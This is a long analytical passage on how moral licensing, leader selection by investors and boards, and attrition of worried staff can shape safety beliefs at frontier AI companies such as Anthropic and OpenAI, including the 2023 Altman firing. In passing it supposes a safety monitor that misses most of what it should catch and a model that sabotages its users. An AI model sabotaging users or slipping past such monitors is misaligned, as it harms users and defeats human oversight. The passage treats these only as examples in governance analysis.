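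None of them proposed to stop building. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He also wanted democratic countries to slow down by no more than their lead over China allowed. His proposal would slow development, but it falls well short of the temporary ban that Coxon had suggested.

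Critics doubted the motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said the calls were otherwise a bid for favourable rules or an election-season stunt. Berkowitz noted that volunteering might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, since Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits Amodei's own, because the incidents he cited had happened that summer.

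The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Altman announced that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Nolan had reported three days before the calls that the listing was already slipping towards 2027, so the delay may have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed. OpenAI had also begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra, two weeks before Altman endorsed a slower pace.

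Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and by November it had begun working with some. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. In October six AI companies signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, and Amodei says the accord recommends similar steps across the industry. In November, the month of Anthropic's stock market debut, he proposed a law that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still called a pause in development infeasible and undesirable.

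The evaluators may matter most, because they can see much of what the staff see and didn't choose the strategy. They could also weaken the case for building, because safety-minded researchers have less need to found a company if outsiders can do good safety work inside other people's.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful work can make the risk acceptably small. He adds that Amodei "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but the history complicates it. By his own account, Amodei was already working on the risks of AI in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, and had concluded that they depended on how people built AI. He had also been building AI for two years by then, and was asking himself whether he should be working in the field at all.

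## Moral licensing at companies with a reputation for safety

The sacrifices Anthropic has made for its mission could make its staff more careful, because they have come to see themselves as careful people, or could make them feel they have earned the right to be less careful. Psychologists call the second response moral licensing, in which people allow themselves a questionable act because of earlier good conduct or a good reputation.

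### Credits and credentials

Suppose a safety lead at an AI company has spent months building new tests and must decide whether to approve a launch with one test unfinished. The lead may think that approving the launch would be slightly wrong, but that months of hard work make up for it. This is licensing through moral credits, in which good deeds build up credit and a bad one uses some of it. Or the lead may think that a careful person like them would feel uncomfortable if the launch were dangerous, so the unfinished test can't matter much. This is licensing through moral credentials, in which a good record changes how a person interprets an ambiguous act.

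Only moral credentials can produce a sincere belief that suits the company, because a lead who relies on them comes to think the launch is fine. Someone who uses moral credits to excuse the same launch still thinks it is careless and would admit it in private.

According to *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), credits and credentials should also work in different situations. Credits can offset a plainly bad act, but only in a different area from the good ones, since otherwise the person looks like a hypocrite. Credentials work when the act is ambiguous and in the same area. Showing that you aren't sexist may help you excuse a doubtful hiring decision, but not stealing.

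It can be reasonable to rely on a company's good record. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and careless ones are three times as likely to launch with a test unfinished. Someone who sees such a launch and knows nothing else should put the chance that the company is careless at 75 percent. If the company's record had already lowered that chance to 10 percent, the launch should raise it only to 25 percent. If the company did something more blatant, which a careless company was 30 times as likely to do, the two figures would be 97 percent and 77 percent, so the record would do much less to reduce suspicion. But a record deserves this weight only if a careless company would have struggled to build it, and a careless company can easily publish a safety policy. Even if a company is careful, the model it launches may still be dangerous.

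### Monin and Miller's experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) introduced the idea of credentials with three experiments on Princeton students. The first experiment had 200 students in three groups. One group judged five blatantly sexist statements about "most women", which were easy to reject. Another judged the same statements about "some women", which were harder to reject, and the third judged none. All the students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to bargain with builders. They rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant neither.

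Men who had judged the blatant statements leaned most towards hiring a man, averaging 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the milder statements and 4.6 for men who had judged none. Another group of men, who read the blatant statements but had no chance to reject them, showed no such effect. Women's answers hardly differed between groups, perhaps because the blatant statements insulted them.

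In the second experiment, 132 students first chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The best applicant was a woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The first group then leaned further towards a man for the cement job, or towards a white officer for a police force with racist staff, scoring 4.8 compared with 4.4 for the other students. Choosing the best-qualified applicant is very weak evidence that someone isn't prejudiced, so the students seem to have given themselves far too much credit for it.

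The third experiment tested whether students were only trying to impress the experimenter. Some answered the police question for a second experimenter, who they thought would not know about their first choice. They leaned towards a white officer about as much as students who had one experimenter throughout (averages of 4.8 and 4.9). Students without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly reassure people about themselves, but the experiment had only 30 students in three groups.

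None of this shows that students changed their minds about the jobs. Monin and Miller thought credentials made people more comfortable expressing a preference they already had. On this account, the credentials changed what people believed their answer implied about them.

### A shrinking effect

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31, where

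d = (average with a licence − average without) / standard deviation.

Moral licensing made people behave worse by about a third of a standard deviation. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies that found little or no effect often went unpublished.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways, using a later collection of studies. Their first method compares each study's effect with its standard error (SE), which is larger in small studies. The line that fitted best was

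d = −0.05 + 1.36 × SE.

A study of 80 people has a standard error of about 0.22, for which the line gives an effect of 0.25. For a study of 3,000 people, it gives roughly zero. If small studies get published mainly when their effects are large, the best guess at the true effect is the line's value at a standard error of zero, which is −0.05. The second method, which estimates how often journals leave out nonsignificant results, gave an effect of 0.18.

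The first correction may go too far. A replication of Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 people found an effect of 0.15, while the line predicts almost no effect for a study that size. But 0.15 is much smaller than the original 0.87, and two other sets of large licensing studies, with 801 and 1,274 people, found no effect.

A newer analysis suggests that moral licensing is stronger when people are observed. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 effects from more than 20,000 people. The licensing effect was moderate when participants reported to the experimenter or got feedback on their answers, and small or absent when they were alone. They suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than building one, so people who have already impressed an observer can relax a little.

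The table expresses these estimates as the chance that a randomly chosen person with a licence behaves worse than one without, assuming that behaviour follows a bell curve. A chance of 50 percent would mean no effect.

| Evidence | Effect size | Chance that the person with a licence behaves worse |
|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller's original effect | 0.87 | 73% |
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 59% |
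| Kuper and Bott, first correction | −0.05 | 49% |
| Kuper and Bott, second correction | 0.18 | 55% |
| Replication with 3,134 people | 0.15 | 54% |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed | 0.51 to 0.65 | 64% to 68% |
| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved | −0.01 to 0.13 | 50% to 54% |

Moral licensing now looks weak on average, and it may not occur at all in private. It could be considerably stronger in front of an audience, but that estimate is based on only 11 effects and 546 people. The studies with an audience may also have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

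The evidence for credentials is weaker still. Rotella and colleagues expected more licensing when the second act was ambiguous, as the theory of credentials implies, but didn't find it. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects and found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad acts, such as cheating. Based on the theory, they had expected it where people merely failed to do good, because that is easier to excuse. If people relax because they have impressed an audience, they may not have changed their minds about anything. Licensing may therefore explain some bad behaviour without explaining many sincere beliefs.

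### Good works and bad conduct at companies

In 2008 BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, said the company's safety record was among the best in the industry. Two years later the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* gives Volkswagen and Enron as further examples of companies that built a good reputation before a scandal. Such cases are weak evidence, because people choose them after the scandal and overlook the well-regarded companies that never had one.

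Ormiston and Wong (2013), in *License to Ill*, looked for the pattern more systematically by following 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500 list whose chief executives had received a fair amount of press coverage. Companies that had done more good works, such as charitable giving, later did more harm to the people who depended on them. According to Sean Nealon, who described the study for the University of California, about five good actions gave a company licence for one bad one. The link was stronger when the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

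The ratio makes the result sound more precise than it is. Large companies do more of everything, good and bad, and journalists watch them more closely. This could produce a link between good works and misconduct even if nobody felt licensed. A company that expects trouble may also do good works beforehand to soften the reaction.

An experiment can deal with these problems. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people for a short job and told some of them about the employer's good works. This made 24 percent more of them shirk their main duties. In an earlier version of the study, the employer promised a donation to UNICEF's education programmes. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports that the effect was statistically significant only when the message added that the donation was "on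 behalf of all workers who help us with this project". It makes sense that workers would need to feel the good deed was partly theirs, but depending on this wording makes the result rather fragile.

Burbano and Chiles found the opposite. They hired online workers to make market research calls to phone numbers that the researchers secretly owned, so they could tell which calls the workers had made. Workers who heard about the employer's social responsibility falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls, out of five, than those who didn't. Making workers sign an honour code cut false reports by 0.54 calls. Neither measure stopped workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned. In a related survey, people said they would feel worse about lying to an employer that did good.

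Both experiments measured how workers treated their employer, which is very different from how a company treats the public. Like most research on licensing, they also followed individuals over a short time. At a company, many people make decisions over years, and some of them joined long after the good deeds.

Still, many people at a safety-focused AI company probably feel that its good deeds are partly theirs. Someone who took the job to reduce the risk from AI may feel that working there is itself a good deed. List and Momeni's result suggests such a person might cut corners more easily, while Burbano and Chiles' suggests they would feel worse about doing so.

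### Telling a licence from an argument

Suppose an AI company says its safety work has earned it the right to build a more capable model. The speaker may not know whether they are arguing that the work makes building the model less dangerous or using past good conduct to excuse a risky act, which would be moral licensing.

Suppose the company's past research has cut the risk of catastrophe from 12 percent to 9 percent. The new model would add 2 points to the risk, and the research it made possible would remove 1. Building the model would therefore raise the risk to 10 percent, so on safety grounds the company shouldn't build it. Its leaders could truthfully reply that the world would still be safer than if the company had never existed. But they would be using a past good deed to excuse a new harm, because the earlier 3-point reduction remains whether or not they build the model.

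Amodei's case for staying at the frontier depends on what Anthropic will be able to learn from frontier models and whom it will influence. But people can treat even a good argument as a moral licence if they remember its conclusion and stop checking its premises.

The clearest sign of whether a company is using its safety work as a moral licence is how it responds when some of that work fails. Suppose researchers find that a monitoring system misses most of the behaviour it was meant to catch. If the case for a launch relied on that system, the company should delay the launch or find another safeguard. If it goes ahead anyway because its staff have worked so hard on safety, it is treating their effort as a licence. The kind of safety work the company has done should also matter. Better protection against biological weapons doesn't make a model less likely to sabotage its users, and donating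 to charity doesn't make a model safer.

The timing of safety announcements is less helpful for identifying moral licensing. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they weren't racist. A company might make a burst of safety announcements before a launch for a similar reason, but a careful company would also do a lot of safety work just before a launch.

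A company could test for moral licensing by asking staff to judge the same ambiguous test result, after reminding half of them of something admirable but irrelevant, such as the company's donations. If the reminded group were more lenient, that would be evidence of licensing. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the company would need about 700 people in each group, which is more staff than most safety teams have.

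### When a reputation makes people stricter

A good record can also make people more likely to behave well again. In a classic experiment that Monin and Miller describe, people who had answered a short telephone survey about household products were later more willing to let five men inspect their home for two hours. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Monin and Miller suggested that refusing the second request would have made people's earlier helpfulness look shallow. Ferguson and colleagues found that the average effect was larger in foot-in-the-door studies that used requests to help others than in the studies that showed licensing.

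By the same reasoning, a company known for safety has more to lose from a lapse, which could make its past conduct look like marketing. Donnelly's slides *Moral Licensing* (2024) cite research in which good deeds that required a sacrifice led to more good deeds, while those that didn't led to licensing. Donnelly adds that psychologists don't understand well when each effect occurs. On that evidence, Anthropic's partial pause in releases in November 2026 should make it more careful afterwards, while a statement of principles might make it less careful.

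Whether a lapse harms a respected company more than it would harm another probably depends on how clear the lapse is. Observers condemn even a hit-and-run less harshly if they know that the driver has helped homeless people, according to *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, but that good deed is unrelated to the offence. In research that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people judged a blatant offence harshly and called the offender a hypocrite when the earlier good deeds were in the same area. An obvious safety failure at a safety-focused company is an offence of this kind, but the company's reputation may lead people to excuse an ambiguous failure.

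A safety-focused company might therefore be strict about clear promises and more relaxed about judgement calls. This matters at Anthropic, which has dropped its promise to pause and now relies more on judgement. That makes careless decisions harder to recognize, and staff who trust the company's record may find them easier to defend.

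## How investors, boards and markets select leaders by belief

Selection works on leaders as well as staff, and a company can choose a leader with convenient beliefs without meaning to.

### The most optimistic of ten

Ten people apply to run a company, and each forecasts what its new product will earn. It will earn $100 million, though nobody knows that yet. The candidates are equally good judges, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of $40 million. The board chooses the most confident candidate, the one with the highest forecast.

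On average, that candidate expects $162 million. The highest of n such errors averages

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations above zero, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error falls below x. This is half the average gap between the highest and lowest errors, for which Cook, in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives a formula. For ten candidates it comes to 1.54, the value in a table from the University of Washington.

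| Candidates | Average error of the most optimistic, in standard deviations | That candidate's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100 million |
| 3 | 0.85 | $134 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | $162 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | $200 million |

All ten candidates were unbiased judges, but the board's selection process produced a very biased chief executive. The winner believes the forecast and would repeat it in private. Anyone who checked the winner's reasoning would find only ordinary mistakes, much like those of the other nine.

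Real candidates read the same news, so their errors overlap. If half the variance of their errors is shared, the winner of ten is about 1.1 standard deviations too optimistic instead of 1.5. Boards also look at more than confidence, but they can end up with an optimist without ever asking for a forecast. Suppose a board picks whoever interviews best, and interview performance has a correlation of 0.3 with optimism. The best interviewee of ten is then still 0.46 standard deviations too optimistic, and expects $118 million.

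Similarly, a founder who compares ten plans and picks the best-looking one has probably picked one they overrated. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) models this with rational people who start from different prior beliefs and each choose the action they think most likely to succeed. On average, they overestimate their chances. Other familiar biases follow from the same assumptions. Each founder expects to do better than the rest, because each thinks the others chose worse plans. Founders also credit their plan if it succeeds but blame outside events if it fails, because they still think the plan was good.

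A founder who knew about this effect could allow for it by lowering the estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) recommend such a correction for formal decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*, but people don't seem to make it unprompted. In the four studies of *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose. The theory being tested implies that people overrate these options even before choosing them, so their optimism can be explained without a wish to justify the choice. The effect was larger when there were many options, when their true values were close together and when people were less certain of those values. At least two of these conditions apply to someone deciding how best to make AI safe, who has many options and very little certainty.

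### Who starts a company, and who pays for it

People who expect to succeed are more likely to try. Several studies cited in *Entrepreneurial Optimism and the Market for New Issues* (2015) found that optimists are more likely to become entrepreneurs. About half of new companies fold within four years, according to Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*. Founders go ahead mostly because they underestimate this danger, and less because they enjoy risk.

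The founders of a safety-focused AI company also have to judge whether the company will do more good than harm. Suppose it would really do some harm, and that a researcher would have to be wrong by more than one standard deviation to think otherwise. Any one researcher has a 16 percent chance of making that mistake. If ten researchers consider the idea independently, and any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is

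1 − 0.84¹⁰ = 0.82.

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It makes the founders' sincerity weak evidence that founding Anthropic was a good idea, but it doesn't show that it was a mistake, because someone would also have acted on a good idea.

Investors can prefer an optimistic founder even if they don't share the optimism. Say an investor gives a start-up a 50 percent chance of success and its founder gives it 80 percent. The investor offers the founder an extra $4 million if it succeeds, in return for assets worth $10 million if it fails. By the founder's estimate the deal is worth

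0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = $1.2 million,

and by the investor's estimate it is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = $3 million.

A founder who agreed with the investor about the odds would expect to lose $3 million and would refuse.

Landier and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, modelled how optimistic and realistic entrepreneurs choose between short-term and long-term debt. Short-term debt lets a lender step in and impose changes if a business does badly. Optimists accept it because they don't expect that to happen, while realists choose long-term debt, which evens out good and bad results. Consistent with the model, French entrepreneurs whose forecasts proved too optimistic used more short-term debt, even after Landier and Thesmar allowed for how risky their firms were. This is evidence that optimists and realists end up with different contracts, but it doesn't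 show that lenders favour optimists overall.

A company's survival depends partly on whether its leader's beliefs are right. At the frontier of AI, leaders who believed that much larger models would be much more capable spent heavily on computing power, and many who doubted it fell behind. The belief was convenient for anyone raising money, and it was also largely correct. But a founder who was right about model size may still be wrong about safety. A company soon runs out of money if nobody wants its product, but it can underestimate the risk of catastrophe and still do very well until one happens.

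### Promotion and share options

Companies often promote whoever gets the best results. Suppose five cautious managers each earn the company $5 million, and five overconfident ones each take a gamble that earns $10 million or nothing, with equal odds. The two groups earn the same on average. But the best result comes from an overconfident manager unless all five gambles fail, which happens one time in 32.

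The economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor published a model in 2008, summarized in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, of how overconfident managers become chief executives. Managers compete to replace a retiring chief executive, and the overconfident ones underestimate risks and so take bigger ones, which makes them more likely to get the highest payoff by luck and be promoted. In the model, moderate overconfidence can benefit shareholders because a cautious chief executive turns down risky projects that are worth doing. Too much overconfidence leads to bad investments.

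There is some evidence that real boards do this. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that companies promoting from within tended to choose the more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were especially likely to get the job if the directors were busy or hard to remove, perhaps because such boards mistake luck for skill. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* found that overconfident chief executives were disproportionately common in innovative industries.

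Researchers often identify overconfident executives by how they handle share options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's job, reputation and much of their wealth already depend on one company, and they usually can't sell their options or bet against its shares. A risk-averse chief executive should therefore cash in the options once the share price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classed Forbes 500 chief executives as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their exposure to their company. A widely used version of the measure counts those who keep an option until its final year even though the share price is at least 40 percent above the option's fixed price. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared this version with assessments of executives' personalities.

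Malmendier and Tate found that investment depended more on incoming cash at companies run by overconfident executives, particularly companies that relied on issuing shares. An executive who thinks the market undervalues the company will be reluctant to sell new shares, and so will invest freely only when the company has cash to spare.

Like the mortgage managers who kept their homes, these executives risk their own money. But they may also hold options because they have good private information or because selling would alarm investors. *Does CEOs holding of vested options measure overconfidence* followed chief executives from one company to another, found that company and market conditions strongly influenced whether they held their options, and entirely rejects option holding as a measure of overconfidence.

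Even a perfect measure of overconfidence in sitting leaders wouldn't show that boards had selected for it, because holding power may also produce it. Comparing candidates before the appointment, as the study of internal promotions did, is a better test.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders tried to prevent investors from controlling it. When they added a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control, including the power to dismiss the chief executive.

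The board used that right on 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, fired Sam Altman on a video call while Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Karen Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. The board's public reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, later testified that he "never got clarity" about this, and called the firing "amateur city" (AI News, 2026).

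The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She had earlier told the directors about problems with Altman's management but now tried to bring him back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and directors explored a merger with a rival AI company, Arise News reported.

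Altman returned within five days, with a new board. Of the four directors who had fired him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

Several of those involved testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Toner said Altman's firing had no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to CBS News. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and had been thinking about such concerns for about a year. Murati testified that Altman had once told her, falsely, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal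 safety board.

Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost the suit in May. But the suit was about OpenAI's change of purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right about Altman.

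In five days, OpenAI's board went from wanting Altman gone to accepting him, mostly because its members changed. Sutskever changed his vote, but he testified that he supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, which he could have done while still believing everything in his memo. Murati likewise said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly, although she had testified to doubts about Altman's leadership. In Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize how much her own choice would influence the outcome.

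There is limited evidence that investors in this case chose the leader whose beliefs suited them. The board complained about Altman's honesty and never said that he was too optimistic about AI. Staff had many reasons to want him back. They may have thought the firing unfair, especially since the board explained so little, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. A board with a clear, documented safety complaint might have done better.

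The episode is better evidence about who could choose OpenAI's leader. The board had the legal power, but it needed staff to do the work and Microsoft to supply money and computers. According to California Insider, Altman later said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. If so, the beliefs of investors and staff mattered more to the choice of leader than OpenAI's founders had intended.

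### What investors have asked for

Investors had influenced OpenAI before then. When Altman sought Microsoft's first investment, several of its executives were willing but Bill Gates had doubts, according to 中国企业家杂志. OpenAI had shown him game-playing AI and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, but neither impressed him. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, understand scientific ideas and answer questions. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 came closest, so researchers decided to train a larger model on more data to win him over. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Some people on Dario Amodei's team, then at OpenAI, thought the deal gave Microsoft more access to the technology than Altman had told them it would.

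An investor's preference for language models gave the people at OpenAI who believed in them an early advantage over colleagues who preferred to work on robots or games. Language models worked so well that they might have become OpenAI's focus anyway.

Later investors wanted changes to the company itself. According to press reports, those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it didn't convert to a for-profit structure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, and its nonprofit kept formal control.

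Investors who make funding conditional on a change of structure don't require anyone to hold a particular belief. But a chief executive who thought the old structure was essential for safety would have to refuse the money or act against their own judgement. One who thought the structure was out of date could sign happily. If a company needs the money to stay at the frontier, the second kind of person is more likely to be running it a few years later.

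A share listing adds another test of belief. In the standard theory, founders know more than buyers about what their company is worth and can show their confidence by keeping a large stake. The more they keep, the more buyers will pay. This signal is supposed to be reliable because keeping so much wealth in one company is risky. But *Entrepreneurial Optimism and the Market for New Issues* points out that the theory relies on founders' beliefs being accurate. An optimist with a mediocre company will also keep a large stake, and buyers will pay more for the shares. Even Dario and Daniela Amodei's fairly small sales put off some Anthropic investors. A founder with serious doubts who wanted to sell half their stake would presumably have alarmed them much more.

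Listing can also affect which projects a company prioritizes. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to struggle to balance safety research against developing models that would win customers, as they prepared to sell shares. The effect of listing is hard to separate from that of ordinary competition, because both companies needed customers long before they planned to list.

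### Choosing for ability

Investors may be choosing able people who happen to be optimistic. Confident leaders can attract better staff and persuade them to work harder, which makes success more likely. In their slides, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues cite research that links overconfidence to investment in innovation, and over-optimism to managers working harder to meet their own forecasts. They also list drawbacks, such as underestimating risks and overinvesting.

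The candidate with the highest forecast can be both better than the others and too optimistic. Suppose the real prospects of ten candidates vary as much as the errors in their forecasts. On average, the candidate with the highest forecast will have prospects 1.09 standard deviations better than the typical candidate's and will overestimate them by the same amount. Investors are right to prefer this candidate, but they should believe only half of the amount by which the forecast exceeds the average.

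The benefits of confidence also depend on what a leader is confident about. Staff who believe a product will sell may work harder and make it sell. If they believe a model is safe, they will probably test it less, and the belief does nothing to make it safer.

A stronger objection is that investors evidently don't insist on leaders who think AI is harmless, since they have given vast sums to people who worry about it. Anthropic made its record share offering about ten weeks after Evan Hubinger publicly warned about extinction. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI. The company had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, while promising to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

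Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence intend to build very powerful AI. Their founders can be very frightened of it, as long as they conclude that the best response is to build it themselves. A researcher who agrees with Hubinger about the danger but concludes that nobody should build superintelligence yet has no frontier company for investors to fund.

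## How the departure of dissenters changes what an organization believes

A researcher who thinks it is too early for anyone to build superintelligence can still take a job at a company that is trying to build it, but may not stay long. If such people keep leaving, the average opinion at the company moves towards its plans, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

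The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that what an organization is like depends more on its people than on its structure or technology. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarizes the three-stage cycle he described. People apply to organizations whose members seem similar to them (attraction). The organization prefers applicants who resemble its current staff (selection, which for Schneider means only hiring). Recruits then discover how well they really fit, and those who fit badly tend to leave (attrition). With each round, the staff should become more alike.

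Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations and found that managers in the same organization had relatively similar personalities. Because the comparison covered only one point in time, it couldn't show whether they were becoming more similar. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, followed staff over time at three South Korean companies (a manufacturer, a bank and a drug company, according to the Fox School of Business, 2018). Personalities within the companies became more alike, especially in extraversion, and hiring contributed more to this than departures did. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* looked specifically at who stays and found no support for growing similarity.

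The evidence for attrition, the stage that matters most here, is rather weak, and it concerns personality rather than beliefs. Someone who thinks their work might help to kill everyone has a much stronger reason to quit than an introvert in a noisy office.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a disappointing organization, which he called exit, and complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. The idea grew out of his puzzlement that Nigeria's railways performed badly without provoking much demand for reform. Lowenstein (2025) explains that the most dissatisfied freight customers had switched to private truckers, so the railways no longer heard from the people who would have complained the loudest.

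Internal dissent is therefore weaker when people can easily leave. But dissenters still need to be able to leave, because managers can safely ignore someone who never will. OpenAI's staff combined protest with possible departure in 2023, when they threatened to resign unless Sam Altman returned. A safety researcher who resigns alone has much less bargaining power, and none after leaving.

Worried staff at OpenAI can move to Anthropic, where they can keep working on frontier models at a company that talks more about the danger. This may be good for Anthropic's safety work, but it also makes it easier for critics to leave OpenAI.

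### A hundred staff over three years

Take a company with 100 staff, half of them worried about its plans. Each year 30 percent of the worried staff leave, and 10 percent of the others do. The company hires nobody, and nobody changes their mind. After three years it has

50 × 0.7³ ≈ 17 worried staff and 50 × 0.9³ ≈ 36 others,

so the worried share has fallen from 50 percent to 32 percent. An annual survey would show it falling to 44 percent, then 38, then 32. Managers who saw those results might well think they had been successfully reassuring people.

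The worried share falls because the two groups leave at different rates. If both groups left at 20 percent a year, the company would lose just as many people in the first year, but the worried share would stay at 50 percent.

Hiring can slow the fall or speed it up, depending on whom the company hires.

| Hiring | Share of recruits who are worried | Worried share of staff after three years |
|---|---|---|
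| None | – | 32% |
| Replaces everyone who leaves | 50% | 38% |
| Replaces everyone who leaves | 20% | 25% |
| Doubles its staff every year | 50% | 46% |
| Doubles its staff every year | 20% | 19% |

At a company that doubles in size every year, people hired in the past 12 months make up at least half the staff, so the typical employee's views soon depend mostly on whom the company hires. Frontier AI companies have grown very quickly, so who applies and who gets an offer probably affect the views of their workforce as a whole more than who resigns, though resignations get more press coverage. Departures matter more in small teams and among senior staff, whom a company can't replace by hiring new graduates.

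### When the remaining staff count heads

Nobody in the example has changed their mind so far, but the new majority could cause some people to. A worried employee still there after three years sees that 36 staff are calm and only 17 are worried, and may wonder what the calm ones know.

Suppose the employee assumes that each person judges independently and has a 55 percent chance of being right about whether the plans are safe. A majority of 19 should then multiply the odds that they are safe by

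(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁹ ≈ 45.

That reassuring conclusion is mistaken. The company started with 100 opinions, which were evenly split and so gave no evidence either way. The only change since then is that some people have left and the employee has stopped counting their opinions. Real colleagues don't judge independently, so the mistake would be smaller in practice, but it would still favour the company.

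Resignations can also have the opposite effect. Someone who gives up a good salary shows that they are serious, and colleagues who respected them may become more worried. But this happens only if the colleagues know why the person left.

### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic said they did so because of their beliefs. They left together, so OpenAI lost a whole faction that shared a view of safety, and most people at the new company held that view from the start. OpenAI still employed other people who worried about the same things.

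Several of those people left in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control superintelligence, left within hours of each other. Leike said he left because he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that safety had come second to products. He soon joined Anthropic. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, but publicly said only that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him and that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

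The news site Vox then revealed why former staff had said so little. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, expecting this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

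Such an agreement stops departing employees from warning their former colleagues. Employees who stay and hear no reason for a departure may assume that the person wanted a change. The lack of public criticism from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

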